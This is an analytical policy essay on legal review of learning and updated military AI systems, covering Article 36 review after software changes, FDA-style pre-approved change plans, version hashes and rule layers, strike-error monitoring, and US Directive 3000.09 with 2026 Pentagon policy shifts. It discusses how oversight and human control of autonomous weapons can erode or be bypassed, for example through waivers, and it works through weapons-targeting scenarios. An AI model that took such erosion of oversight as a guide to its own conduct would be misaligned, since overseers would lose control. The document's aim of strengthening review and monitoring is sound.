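A weapon that keeps learning after fielding can pass legal review if its learning has limits that reviewers can check. A gun that may correct its aim by at most two metres, and whose target recognition is frozen, could plausibly pass. A drone that keeps learning what a tank looks like should fail review for use over farmland, because nobody could tell the officer what it will attack next week. It might still pass for use over desert with no civilians in reach, since even a badly altered model would find few unlawful targets there. But that approval would depend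 on limits on where and when the drone is used, and reviewers would still have to consider ambulances and surrendering soldiers.

### What forces do in practice

There seems to be no public report of a fielded weapon that learns in use. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 assessment of Russian and Ukrainian drones, found that people still had to modify and train the models for new or complex environments. This is fairly good evidence about those drones at that time, but armies keep much of their software secret, and CSIS notes that Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt theirs.

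There is also a practical reason to expect attack drones to learn little in use. A drone that destroys itself when it strikes loses whatever it has learned but not transmitted. If engineers retrain the model in a workshop instead, footage from one drone can improve all the others. Learning in use would make more sense for a weapon that survives its missions, such as a gun on a ship.

Retraining by people is established practice in Ukraine. CSIS reports that companies train small models on small datasets so that the software runs on cheap chips and engineers can update it quickly. It adds that recognition models need continuous new data because the enemy keeps improving its camouflage. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* says that The Fourth Law's guidance module allows updates over the air. *Ukraine Offers AI Battlefield Training Data to Drone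 Partners* cites the *New York Times* for the claim that some Ukrainian makers offer drones by subscription, with continuing software updates.

The Ukrainian government supplies much of the data. It opened its battlefield data to allies for training drone software in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026). DW puts the collection at more than two million hours of combat footage, growing by over five terabytes a day. In September, Mukhina's *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (2026) reported that up to twelve British defence companies would be able to train models on the data.

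In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, a Ukrainian defence ministry official explained that developers send their training code to a secure platform and cannot copy or extract the war data. This protects military secrets but may hamper a foreign legal review. If British reviewers wanted to know whether the pictures labelled "tank" included decoys, for example, the manufacturer might have no pictures to show them.

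It is much less clear how often a fielded model receives new parameters. McKee and Colclough think war sometimes requires forces to update their targeting software within hours, but they are not measuring how often armies do so. The weekly innovations Kryzhanivska describes are mostly changes to Russian equipment. An over-the-air update may also change flight control without changing target recognition. So although the enemy changes something at least weekly, nobody outside these companies and armies can say how often they retrain their models in response.

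AI software was still fairly rare on drones in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built. CSIS found that people still made the decisions to attack.

### When the supplier replaces a language model

An army that builds a planning tool on a commercial language model does not control when the supplier releases a new one. The US Department of War (2026), as the administration has renamed the Department of Defense, wants to adopt new models quickly. In a memorandum of 9 January, the secretary ordered officials to arrange for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the government's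 top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

The army may also lose a model for reasons unrelated to its performance. Scientific American reports that Anthropic's Claude was until recently the only large language model publicly known to operate in the Pentagon's classified systems, where it summarised intelligence. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over the company's safety restrictions on military use. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced a six-month phase-out of Claude (Lyons-Burt 2026, *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*). In March a Marine Corps colonel confirmed that the Corps would not use Claude in the Maven targeting system (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other suppliers (Martin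 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

Replacing a language model changes far more than a typical software update does. The screen, the staff and the written instructions may stay the same, but the new model has different parameters and may respond to those instructions differently. Suppose the staff have told the model to list enemy command posts. The old model left out doubtful sites, while the new one includes them and mentions the doubt in a note at the end. An officer used to the old lists may assume every site on a new list is confirmed.

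Drinkall's simulated air war showed how differently two models can behave in the same role, so the army has to find out again what the new one will propose. The strict security checks on a replacement that Scientific American describes do not show this, because a secure model can still propose bad targets. A joint trial of officers and software could, but the one outlined earlier took ten officers about a working week. If a supplier released a new model every two months, an army that always wanted the latest version would need six such trials a year.

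### How the officer's understanding ages

The officer with the farmland drone knows how it behaves and where it fails, both from her training and from the conditions the reviewers attached to their approval.

Suppose an operator learned in January that her drone mistakes excavators for tanks, so she keeps it away from quarries. In April, engineers retrain the model. It now recognises excavators but sometimes attacks combine harvesters. Unaware of this, she still avoids quarries, and in August she launches the drone over wheat fields. She follows every condition and is confident in her decision, but her understanding of the drone is out of date. This may be worse than knowing nothing about it, because then she might have asked someone before launching it.

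Only the engineers who tested the April version might know about the harvesters, but the officer is responsible for the launch. Each update can therefore reopen the gap between knowledge and responsibility that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe.

According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in thirty minutes to a day. An operator with half an hour's training probably knows the controls much better than the errors the system makes. But a course that short is easy to repeat after an update, provided it covers what has changed.

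The maker does not issue a new version number or a notice when the surroundings change. The officer may be the first person able to notice the change, if she can see what the drone hits. When the drone destroys itself in the attack and the radio link is poor, she may see only that it did not come back.

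## How review can continue through a system's service

It would be impractical for an army to repeat its whole review of the farmland drone after every change. Sri Lanka (2023) noted in a diplomatic statement that reviewing autonomous weapons takes considerable staff and money because it requires experts from several disciplines. But if the army never repeated the review, it could end up flying a version of the drone that no reviewer has examined.

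Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, so a government could argue that its duty ends once the drone is in service. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, find a broader basis for review in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions. They read its duty to ensure respect for IHL as requiring states to take reasonable steps to prevent violations. Article 1 is not limited to new weapons or to the time before use. On this reading, a state that learns its drone has begun to attack tractors must take reasonable steps to stop the attacks, whether or not the drone counts as new.

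### Which changes need a new review

Lawand's guide for the ICRC, as Buchan quotes it, extends the duty to review to a weapon "modified in a way that alters its function". A reconnaissance drone that engineers convert to attack tanks clearly meets this test. A drone retrained to recognise tanks covered with tyres does not, because it still finds and attacks tanks, even if the retraining has also made it attack tractors. The same passage also includes any weapon that has passed a review and is "subsequently modified", which, read literally, would cover a weapon that had only been repainted.

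McKee and Colclough explain in their Lieber Institute post that a US Army legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers modify the system in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. The army's National Security Law Division must then review the system again. This is a better test for software, but it is partly circular because engineers often cannot anticipate what a retrained model will do until they have tested it. They therefore need the test results to find out whether they need the review.

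In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano borrow a standard from the Tallinn Manual, an expert group's application of international law to cyber operations. Under the manual, "significant changes" to a tool trigger a new review, but "minor changes" that do not alter its operational effects do not. Vestner and Borgesano admit that the boundary is hard to draw.

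Buchan similarly asks whether a change is material. A state must review a program that defends its own networks again if the program gains the ability to pursue attackers into theirs, but it need not review a drone again if engineers make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. The drone example is right only if something other than fuel limits the drone's flights. Otherwise, a lighter drone may stay in the air for eight hours instead of six, and the length of the search was one of the main things the reviewers had to judge.

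A change in the conditions of use can matter even if the weapon itself is not modified. The barrister at Pump Court Chambers says the changes that may require another review include using the same system in a different environment or against a different class of target.

These tests do not clearly cover a drone whose software is unchanged but which makes more mistakes because the harvest has begun. A working paper by Austria comes closest, proposing that states constantly reassess possible changes in a system's functioning, including machine learning and the datasets behind it. Reviewers could make this more definite by setting a limit in advance, such as the share of strikes that can be wrong before the approval lapses.

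The tests give different answers for the farmland drone:

| Change | Changed function? | Changed use or effects? | Changed conditions of use? | Measured fall in performance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter airframe, same maximum flying time | No | No | No | No |
| Lower score for an attack | No | Probably | No | Yes, if tests show more wrong flags |
| Retraining on tanks with tyres | No | Only if somebody foresees new errors | No | Yes, if tests show new errors |
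| Same software, now over a town | No | Yes | Yes | Only if somebody tests it there |
| Same software and farmland, harvest season | No | Unclear | Arguably | Yes, if somebody is measuring |

An army could avoid relying on any one test by separating testing from legal review. Engineers would test the system after every software change, even one that looked minor. Lawyers would review it again if its function, use or conditions had changed, or if the test results were worse than the results on which the approval was based.

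States have not settled on this or any other rule. Governments had raised the question of modifications in their submissions to the GGE, and it was named as a key challenge at the first Sydney meeting in 2023, according to the Lieber Institute post by Sanders and Cavdarski. In July 2026, Goussac and Liivoja still treated the question as open.

### Reviews in stages

Australia's 2024 guide, quoted by Buchan, describes plans to extend the review of an autonomous weapon from inception through purchase and into service. The lawyers would receive more evidence at each stage and give a more specific answer. While engineers are still designing a drone, for example, the lawyers can say that it will need limits on where and for how long it can operate. Once there is a prototype, they examine trials and attach conditions. Buchan thinks the review just before fielding can be short if the earlier ones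 were favourable. After fielding, each update brings another, smaller review.

The barrister at Pump Court Chambers describes continuing review as a "series of gates" that follows the manufacturer's release schedule. He advises manufacturers to log what changed between versions and what each change does not affect, and to supply test evidence with every update. A government can then review an update quickly, rather than having to start again or decline to buy, as it would with a black box.

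Staged reviews make the state dependent on the manufacturer. The barrister acknowledges that the developer who assembles this evidence is in practice "setting the pace of the review". If the manufacturer logs that an update did not affect target recognition, that is only its opinion unless somebody else has tested the claim. Goussac and Liivoja add in their earlier Lieber Institute post that armed forces increasingly obtain AI much as they buy a service, which doesn't fit a review tied to one purchase. They want governments to decide where reviews belong in accelerated procurement before the pressure to buy quickly leaves no room for them.

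Small updates can also add up. Suppose reviewers approved a drone that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles, and they treat any update as minor if it raises that rate by no more than 0.02 percentage points. After ten minor updates the rate could be 0.3 per cent, three times the original, although nobody approved an increase that large. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version they reviewed in full, rather than the version it replaces.

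Buchan fairly reads Article 36 as requiring a new review only after a material change, and objects to continuous review for that reason. But states can have a continuing duty under the Geneva Conventions even if Article 36 does not impose one, and an army can keep testing its drone without holding a formal review each time. According to Wolf and colleagues, the experts at the second Sydney meeting discussed a related distinction between legal review as a process and as an outcome. An army needs both, because an officer has to know on any given day whether she may launch the drone.

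### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Medical regulators face much the same problem with software that reads scans. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before companies may sell them, and companies often want to improve AI software after the sale. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how they can do so without a new application each time.

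The company describes the changes it plans to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It files this plan with the application for the device so that the FDA can authorise the device and its future modifications at once, as Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) explains. The company may then make the changes named in the plan without asking again, if it follows the plan. According to Mondaq, the guidance also covers version control and updated labelling.

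Suppose a company sells software that finds broken wrists in X-rays and expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Under its plan, the company will retrain the software on pictures from that scanner, test it on 2,000 pictures with confirmed diagnoses, and release it only if it misses no more fractures than before. If the company later wants the software to find broken ankles too, it has to submit the software to the FDA again.

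A plan for the farmland drone could allow engineers to retrain the model when the enemy covers its tanks with something new, but forbid them to add target types, lower the score required for an attack or enlarge the search area. Each new version would have to pass a fixed set of tests, and officers would have to learn what had changed before flying it. This last rule, modelled on the updated labels, would help keep officers' knowledge of the drone up to date.

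However, the comparison fails in two ways. Unlike a fracture, an enemy changes its appearance to fool the software, so those who write a military plan can predict much less of what engineers will need to change. An army also often can't find out what its drone destroyed, whereas hospitals can usually find out later whether a bone was broken.

The two systems also distribute risk differently. A patient accepts some risk from the software because it may help to treat her, but a farmer on a tractor gets nothing from a drone that finds more tanks. A regulator might therefore accept a few more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed fractures, but an army cannot justify more dead farmers by pointing to better recognition of tanks. The FDA is also separate from the companies it regulates, whereas a defence ministry would usually be approving its own plan.

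With advance approval, a ministry could draft a plan so broad that it permits anything. A plan for "improvements to the recognition of military vehicles", for example, would allow engineers to add lorries to the target list. Reviewers can guard against this by working out the worst version of the system that the plan would allow. If they would not have approved that version, the plan is too broad. They can also make the plan expire after a few months or a set number of updates. Somebody still has to check that the engineers followed the plan.

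It is debatable whether a state can make the Article 36 determination for software that doesn't exist yet. The most defensible answer is that it can if the plan's limits and tests would keep every permitted version lawful under the same conditions of use. A commitment to test new versions is not enough by itself, because it does not specify which results are good enough.

### Limits built into the system

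Engineers can build some limits into the drone so that nobody has to remember them. The simplest is to freeze the parameters in the field, so that only a workshop can change them.

To make sure that a drone runs the approved version, engineers can use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes even one parameter, the hash will almost certainly change. The reviewers record the hash of the version they approved, and before each launch the drone calculates the hash of its own software and does not start if the two differ. This also makes it harder for an enemy to substitute a different model. But a matching hash does not show that the approved software still works well against tanks covered in tyres.

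Engineers can also keep the target list and the boundary outside the learned model. The model calculates a score for each type of object, and a separate program of written rules permits an attack only if the type is on the list and the drone is inside the boundary. Retraining the model leaves these rules unchanged, and a reviewer can read them line by line.

The geographic boundary holds whatever the model has learned, unless the enemy jams the system's navigation. The list of permitted targets is a weaker limit because it relies on the model's classifications. If the list permits attacks on tanks and the model classifies an excavator as a tank, the rules will permit an attack on the excavator.

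*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious version for AI agents in general, including autonomous weapons. A registry would link each system to an identified person or organisation. Software would check the system's acts against machine-readable legal terms while it runs, and someone could revoke its authority. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions. Terms such as "excessive" civilian harm would be difficult to make machine-readable, so for now it is more realistic to use the idea for a boundary or a list of versions.

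If an update goes wrong, the army can return to the last approved version, provided that it has kept a copy and can reach its drones before their next launch. Officers need to be told about the change as well, because the old version still has its old faults, which may include the failure to recognise tanks under tyres. Restoring it does not help if the problem came from a change in the surroundings.

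### Watching the system in service

Monitoring is the only way to discover that a frozen model has become less reliable. It requires records of what the drone attacked, independent evidence of what was actually there, and a person outside the unit with the power to suspend the drone's approval, tighten its conditions or send the drone back to the reviewers.

Suppose the reviewers assumed that at most 2 per cent of a drone's strikes would hit the wrong object, and a reconnaissance aircraft films the next 100 strikes. Six of them hit the wrong object. If the true rate were still 2 per cent, the chance of six or more wrong strikes would be only about 1.5 per cent, so the drone has probably become worse. Four wrong strikes would be much weaker evidence, since the chance of at least four is about 14 per cent. An army that suspended the drone at four would therefore interrupt the service of a drone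 that had not become worse about once in every seven batches of 100 strikes, but waiting for six would mean taking longer to notice a real decline.

Many armies could not film 100 strikes, and the strikes they do film may not be typical. They can instead watch for indirect signs, such as a sudden fall in the average score or in the number of tanks found per flight. Such a fall might only mean that the enemy has moved its tanks. To find out, an army can fly the drone's camera over captured tanks and see whether the software still recognises them.

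Reports from soldiers are also useful but tend to be one-sided. A unit under attack will report within minutes that a drone failed to attack a tank. If the drone destroys a tractor twenty kilometres behind enemy lines, the army may never hear of it. Engineers who respond only to soldiers' reports will keep making the drone more likely to attack. An army should therefore look for wrong strikes itself, including in accounts by journalists and aid organisations, as well as collecting reports from its own units.

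A single strike can justify reopening a review. If a drone hits a marked ambulance, its operators should stop using it wherever the mistake could recur until someone has explained why it happened, even if the overall error rate is still below the limit.

### Lawyers near the front

McKee and Colclough's main concern is delay. They argue in the Lieber Institute post that the US Army's central office is a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with innovation at the front. They propose that lawyers in fighting units write preliminary reviews, with higher levels giving final approval as the weapon matures and wider delegation during major combat. A headquarters for the whole theatre of war could review modifications to systems the central office has already approved. The central office could set up a board to fast-track urgent cases, using AI to help sort them.

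Cyber operations offer a precedent. According to Vestner and Borgesano, Germany reviews cyber tools while planning an operation and combines the review with the legally required precautions. Buchan notes that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual thought advice from a lawyer at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review of a cyber weapon.

This precedent helps only a little with the drone. Programmers generally tailor a cyber tool to one operation or target, so the lawyer who knows the operation also knows how the tool will be used. But an update to the drone goes to every unit that flies it, and a lawyer in one brigade knows little about the farmland where another brigade fights.

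Buchan also doubts that commanders and their legal advisers have the technical knowledge to review AI, or have access to people who do. They may lack the legal knowledge too, since a review can extend to human rights law. A brigade's lawyer may also lack independence, because they work for the commander who wants the drone.

Each level could do the work it is best placed to do. Engineers would test the update centrally, and the lawyer near the front would decide whether the results apply where her unit plans to use the drone. She could tighten the conditions on its use at once, such as by keeping it away from farms, but only the central office could loosen them. A poorly informed lawyer would then be more likely to stop the army from attacking a lawful target than to approve an unlawful attack. But the boundary between reviewing a weapon and advising on an operation would become less clear,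 which the experts in Sydney also listed as a challenge.

### Tyres on tanks

In the scenario from McKee and Colclough's symposium, the enemy's tyres defeat the farmland drone. Suppose engineers have a retrained model ready four days later and want to install it on every drone that evening.

The figures in this example are invented. The army makes twenty short flights a day, which together pass ten tanks and 100 civilian vehicles. Before the tanks carried tyres, the drones hit eight tanks a day and wrongly hit a civilian vehicle about once in ten days. With tyres on the tanks, the old model finds only two a day but mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks as often as before. The retrained model finds eight again, but it may have learned to associate tyres with tanks. Two in every hundred civilian vehicles on this farmland carry loose tyres, and a model with this fault would attack half of them,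 or about one a day.

Under a central review, the engineers send the new model to the capital. Testers collect pictures, stage trials and write a report, and the case waits behind several others. The lawyers give their opinion thirty days after the patch was ready. Until then, the army flies the old version or keeps its drones on the ground.

The other procedure combines an advance plan with a lawyer at theatre level. The central reviewers agreed in January that engineers may retrain the model for new coverings on tanks. When the patch is ready, testers run the prescribed tests. The lawyer checks that the engineers have changed nothing else and that the results are within the limits. Officers receive a one-page notice, and the new version is in service after three days.

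The table shows the average results for the thirty days after the patch is ready, assuming that the enemy replaces its lost tanks:

| Procedure | Tanks hit | Civilian vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|
| Central review, old version keeps flying | 60 | 3 |
| Central review, drones stay on the ground | 0 | 0 |
| Advance plan, sound patch | 222 | 3 |
| Advance plan, faulty patch that nobody notices | 222 | 30 |
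| Advance plan, faulty patch that monitoring stops after five days of use | 90 | 8 |

If the patch is sound, a central review leaves the army 162 tanks worse off than the advance plan would and spares no civilians. If the patch is faulty, the advance plan could lead to ten times as many strikes on civilian vehicles. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on whether a test lasting a day or two would find the fault.

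A test would probably reveal the error in this case, if somebody thought to look for it. A model that attacks half of the civilian vehicles carrying tyres has less than one chance in a thousand of making no mistakes on ten of them, if its mistakes are independent. Testers could photograph ten such vehicles in an afternoon. Nobody knew about the tyres in January, so the plan couldn't have listed this test, but it could have required testers to collect pictures of civilian objects with the same feature whenever the enemy adds something to its tanks. A lawyer who drives past farms every day may think of tractors carrying tyres sooner than staff in the capital would.

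A central review may also miss the fault. If its trials include no vehicles with loose tyres, the army will wait thirty days and then install the faulty model. Longer reviews are still worthwhile because live trials in varied conditions may happen to reveal faults that nobody could predict from the change itself.

Critics usually complain that slow reviews leave soldiers with a system known to fail. That is true here, and it is a legal problem as well as a military one. With the old model, the army once hit eighty tanks for each civilian vehicle, but now it hits twenty. Each flight carries the same risk to civilians for a quarter of the military benefit, so a commander who accepted that risk in January has to reconsider it. She could have an officer confirm each target, fly only where there are hardly any civilian vehicles, or use another weapon. Grounding the drones may not protect civilians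 if she replaces them with artillery.

A fast-track board would shorten the wait in the central office but not the trials. If AI sorted the cases, it might give a serious change low priority because the engineers had described it as minor.

Some people worry that fast reviews will become formalities. A lawyer who receives an update every week, with a unit waiting for it, will find it hard to say no. If she has approved forty updates and rejected none, the engineers may be very good, or she may have stopped checking. The central office can find out by re-examining a random sample of her decisions and by occasionally sending her an update with a known fault, which engineers would withdraw before it reached a drone. If she approves the faulty update, the office should suspend her authority to approve updates until it knows why.

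## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States has probably published more than any other country about how it approves autonomous weapons. Its rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2013, the group Article 36 wanted British reviewers to apply a similar condition.

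Two scholars whose analyses of human control are discussed earlier also shaped the directive. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original and later published a commentary on the revision (Scharre, 2023). Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that revised the directive.

### Which weapons need senior approval

AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) reproduces the directive, which sorts weapons by what the operator selects. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive defines autonomous weapons in the usual way and calls one "operator-supervised" if its design lets an operator stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

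Under the directive, as in the GGE's text of September 2026, a category such as "tanks" is not a specific group, so the farmland drone counts as autonomous. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

| Weapon | Category | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches farmland for any tank | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that can attack only the column its officer has found | Semi-autonomous | No |
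| Loitering munition that can attack alone or wait for confirmation | Autonomous, because one of its modes is | Yes |
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles while a sailor watches | Operator-supervised, defending a crewed ship against objects | No |
| Supervised gun that fires by itself at people approaching a base | Operator-supervised, but aimed at people | Yes |
| Device that stops vehicle engines with radio waves, without an operator | Autonomous, but non-lethal and used against objects | No |

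The semi-autonomous category even includes missiles that find their target only after launch, as long as the operator's procedures maximize the chance that the missile will detect only the selected targets. If an officer fires one at a column of tanks behind a hill and a tractor drives into view before the missile arrives, the software selects between the tractor and the tanks, although the missile needed no senior approval. An army could also describe a drone's short search for a column seen ten minutes earlier as semi-autonomous. That description would be implausible for a six-hour search, but the directive sets no numerical limit.

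The directive's exclusions include mines and cyber capabilities. Horowitz told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems (DefenseScoop, 2023). The directive also applies only to weapon systems, which seems to exclude software that only ranks targets on an officer's screen. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would probably bring such software under the directive.

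The directive does not ban any kind of weapon. The 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of decisions, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), but a developer may still propose a weapon that finds and attacks people on its own. The Pentagon would send that proposal to senior officials for review, although the ICRC would prohibit such a weapon.

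### What "appropriate" does not mean

The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper for the GGE, the United States explained that the appropriate level varies between weapons, kinds of fighting and functions of the same weapon. It added that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. People exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use it, as an officer does before launching a drone.

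Pentagon officials have sometimes claimed more than the directive requires. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. People usually take "in the loop" to mean that a person approves each action before the machine takes it. The directive does not require this, and could hardly do so, because it sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without further human input. If switching the weapon on is enough to be in the loop, the official was right, but an officer who did so would then count as in the loop throughout a six-hour search she could not see.

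### What a developer has to show

Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research official. The first approval depends on the design and the plans for testing it. By the second, developers and the armed service that wants the weapon need evidence of several things:

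- Trained operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions.
- The weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks for instructions.
- It works against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- Engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
- Somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, its data and the way forces use it.

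These requirements cover most of what scholars count as control. The technology must also be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Delegations in Geneva dropped explainability and reliability from their text in 2026, so the Pentagon requires more of American developers than the United States accepted in the GGE.

The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" and developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", which is reasonable because a weapon that never attacks is safe but useless. A senior official must set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself includes none. One set of officials could therefore accept a wrong attack on one civilian vehicle in a hundred, and their successors could insist on one in ten thousand, without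 either group departing from the text.

The legal review is separate from senior approval. The armed service that wants the weapon must have lawyers check it against domestic and international law, in preliminary form before development and in full before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and the ship's gun need no senior approval, but they still need this legal review, as do modifications to weapons.

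A useful side effect of the separation is that American lawyers can leave open whether humanitarian law requires human judgment, because policy officials require it anyway. The drawback is that a change in policy could remove this requirement.

### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

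A waiver removes the meeting at which a senior official must confirm that the weapon has been tested, has passed legal review and is designed to allow human judgment. Those requirements still apply, because they appear in other parts of the directive. If the war began tomorrow and the army asked for the farmland drone, its lawyers would still have to give an opinion, but they would give it to the service that wanted the weapon.

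Many weapons in this field already need legal review but not senior approval. For a supervised gun that defends a base against drones, for example, the legal review and the safety tests are the main checks. In a memo of 28 September 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of the lawyers receiving the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials should also grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy. Ten days may be plenty for a gun that resembles one already in service, but for a new recognition model it is enough only if the model was thoroughly tested beforehand.

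### Retesting after a change

Once a weapon has passed its first operational test, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate testing to confirm that they have not damaged critical safety features. Testers also look for new "operating states", which describe what the system is doing, such as searching, tracking or attacking. Each new state needs its own tests, and if engineers change which state can follow which, the whole weapon may have to repeat its operational test.

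The rule does not mention machine learning, but new parameters are plainly a change, so the drone that engineers retrained on tanks covered with tyres would need testing. It is less clear how much testing it would need, because the concept of an operating state suits ordinary software better than a learned model. The retrained drone may now attack tractors, but it still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order as before, so a developer could argue that it has no new operating state and needs only a light test.

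The directive's retesting rule is harder to apply to a weapon that learns in use, because nobody can test the weapon after every observation. The directive doesn't forbid such learning, but the rule, read literally, excludes a drone that keeps learning what a tank looks like, unless officials treat the learning itself as part of what they approved.

A weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Tyres on tanks are a countermeasure, so if officials had approved the drone only against ordinary camouflage, the army might need two more rounds of signatures for a software patch it wanted that evening. Developers can avoid this by asking at the outset for approval against every sort of covering, but that brings back the problem of plans so broad that they permit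 almost anything.

The directive goes further than most proposals for repeat legal reviews on one point. It requires the services to watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for more testing, even if nobody has modified the weapon. That covers a model that has not been updated but starts to make mistakes at harvest time.

### The office that checks the tests

Much of this depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the services that buy weapons. The services run most of the tests, but the office sets the standards for testing, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and others it oversees, and judges whether the results are good enough. Several of the retesting duties apply "as directed by" this office.

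In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that some of its work was redundant. The order did not repeal any duty in the directive, and the services still have to produce test results, but the Pentagon has lost people to question those results. Somebody has to notice that 300 clean trials were ten passes over each of thirty vehicles, or that a manufacturer left out its bad batches. The under secretaries who sign the approval will rarely check for such problems, and a service that has waited three years for its drone has little reason to look for them.

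A smaller office could still do this well for a few dangerous weapons. But its workload is likely to grow, because Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to buy and field uncrewed weapons in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November 2026 set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability.

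The project's leaders have promised that the Pentagon will use evidence to decide which systems to buy in quantity. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that evidence will come from competitions, exercises and performance in combat. Combat is a good test of whether a drone finds tanks, but it is a poor way to measure how often the drone hits tractors by mistake, and such errors can kill people before anyone detects them.

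### What outsiders can see

The directive is public, but how the Pentagon applies it is almost entirely secret. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, which the directive had created seven years earlier. An official at a briefing in January 2023 declined to say whether any had.

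Developers may have kept their weapons inside the exempt categories, in which case the review would have discouraged autonomy without any weapon being refused. The services may have had nothing ready to submit, or officials may have approved weapons in secret. A reader of the directive cannot tell which explanation is correct, and so cannot learn what level of human judgment anyone has found inappropriate.

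Defence acts passed in 2023 and 2024 require the secretary of defence to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. By 4 December no news outlet appeared to have reported a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the text without publicity. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide.

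The memorandum does not make clear what will change. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". An army could meet that definition by monitoring a week of strikes and correcting the software afterwards, which would not help anyone wrongly hit in the first strike. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so part of the policy may never become public.

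Tan (2026) argues for a modest update of the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego worries about a hasty update, and in a letter to Hegseth he asked how a faster process would prevent attacks on American troops and local civilians (Gallego, 2026). He also raised a risk that the ICRC and campaigners seldom discuss, which is that an enemy might trick a badly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally closes its bases to American forces. NOTUS reported that he had still received no reply about a week later.

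In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, a separate document that sets out how American forces choose what to strike. It did not announce the change and has not released the text, which Bloomberg reviewed. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today people initiate them. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. An appendix keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use.

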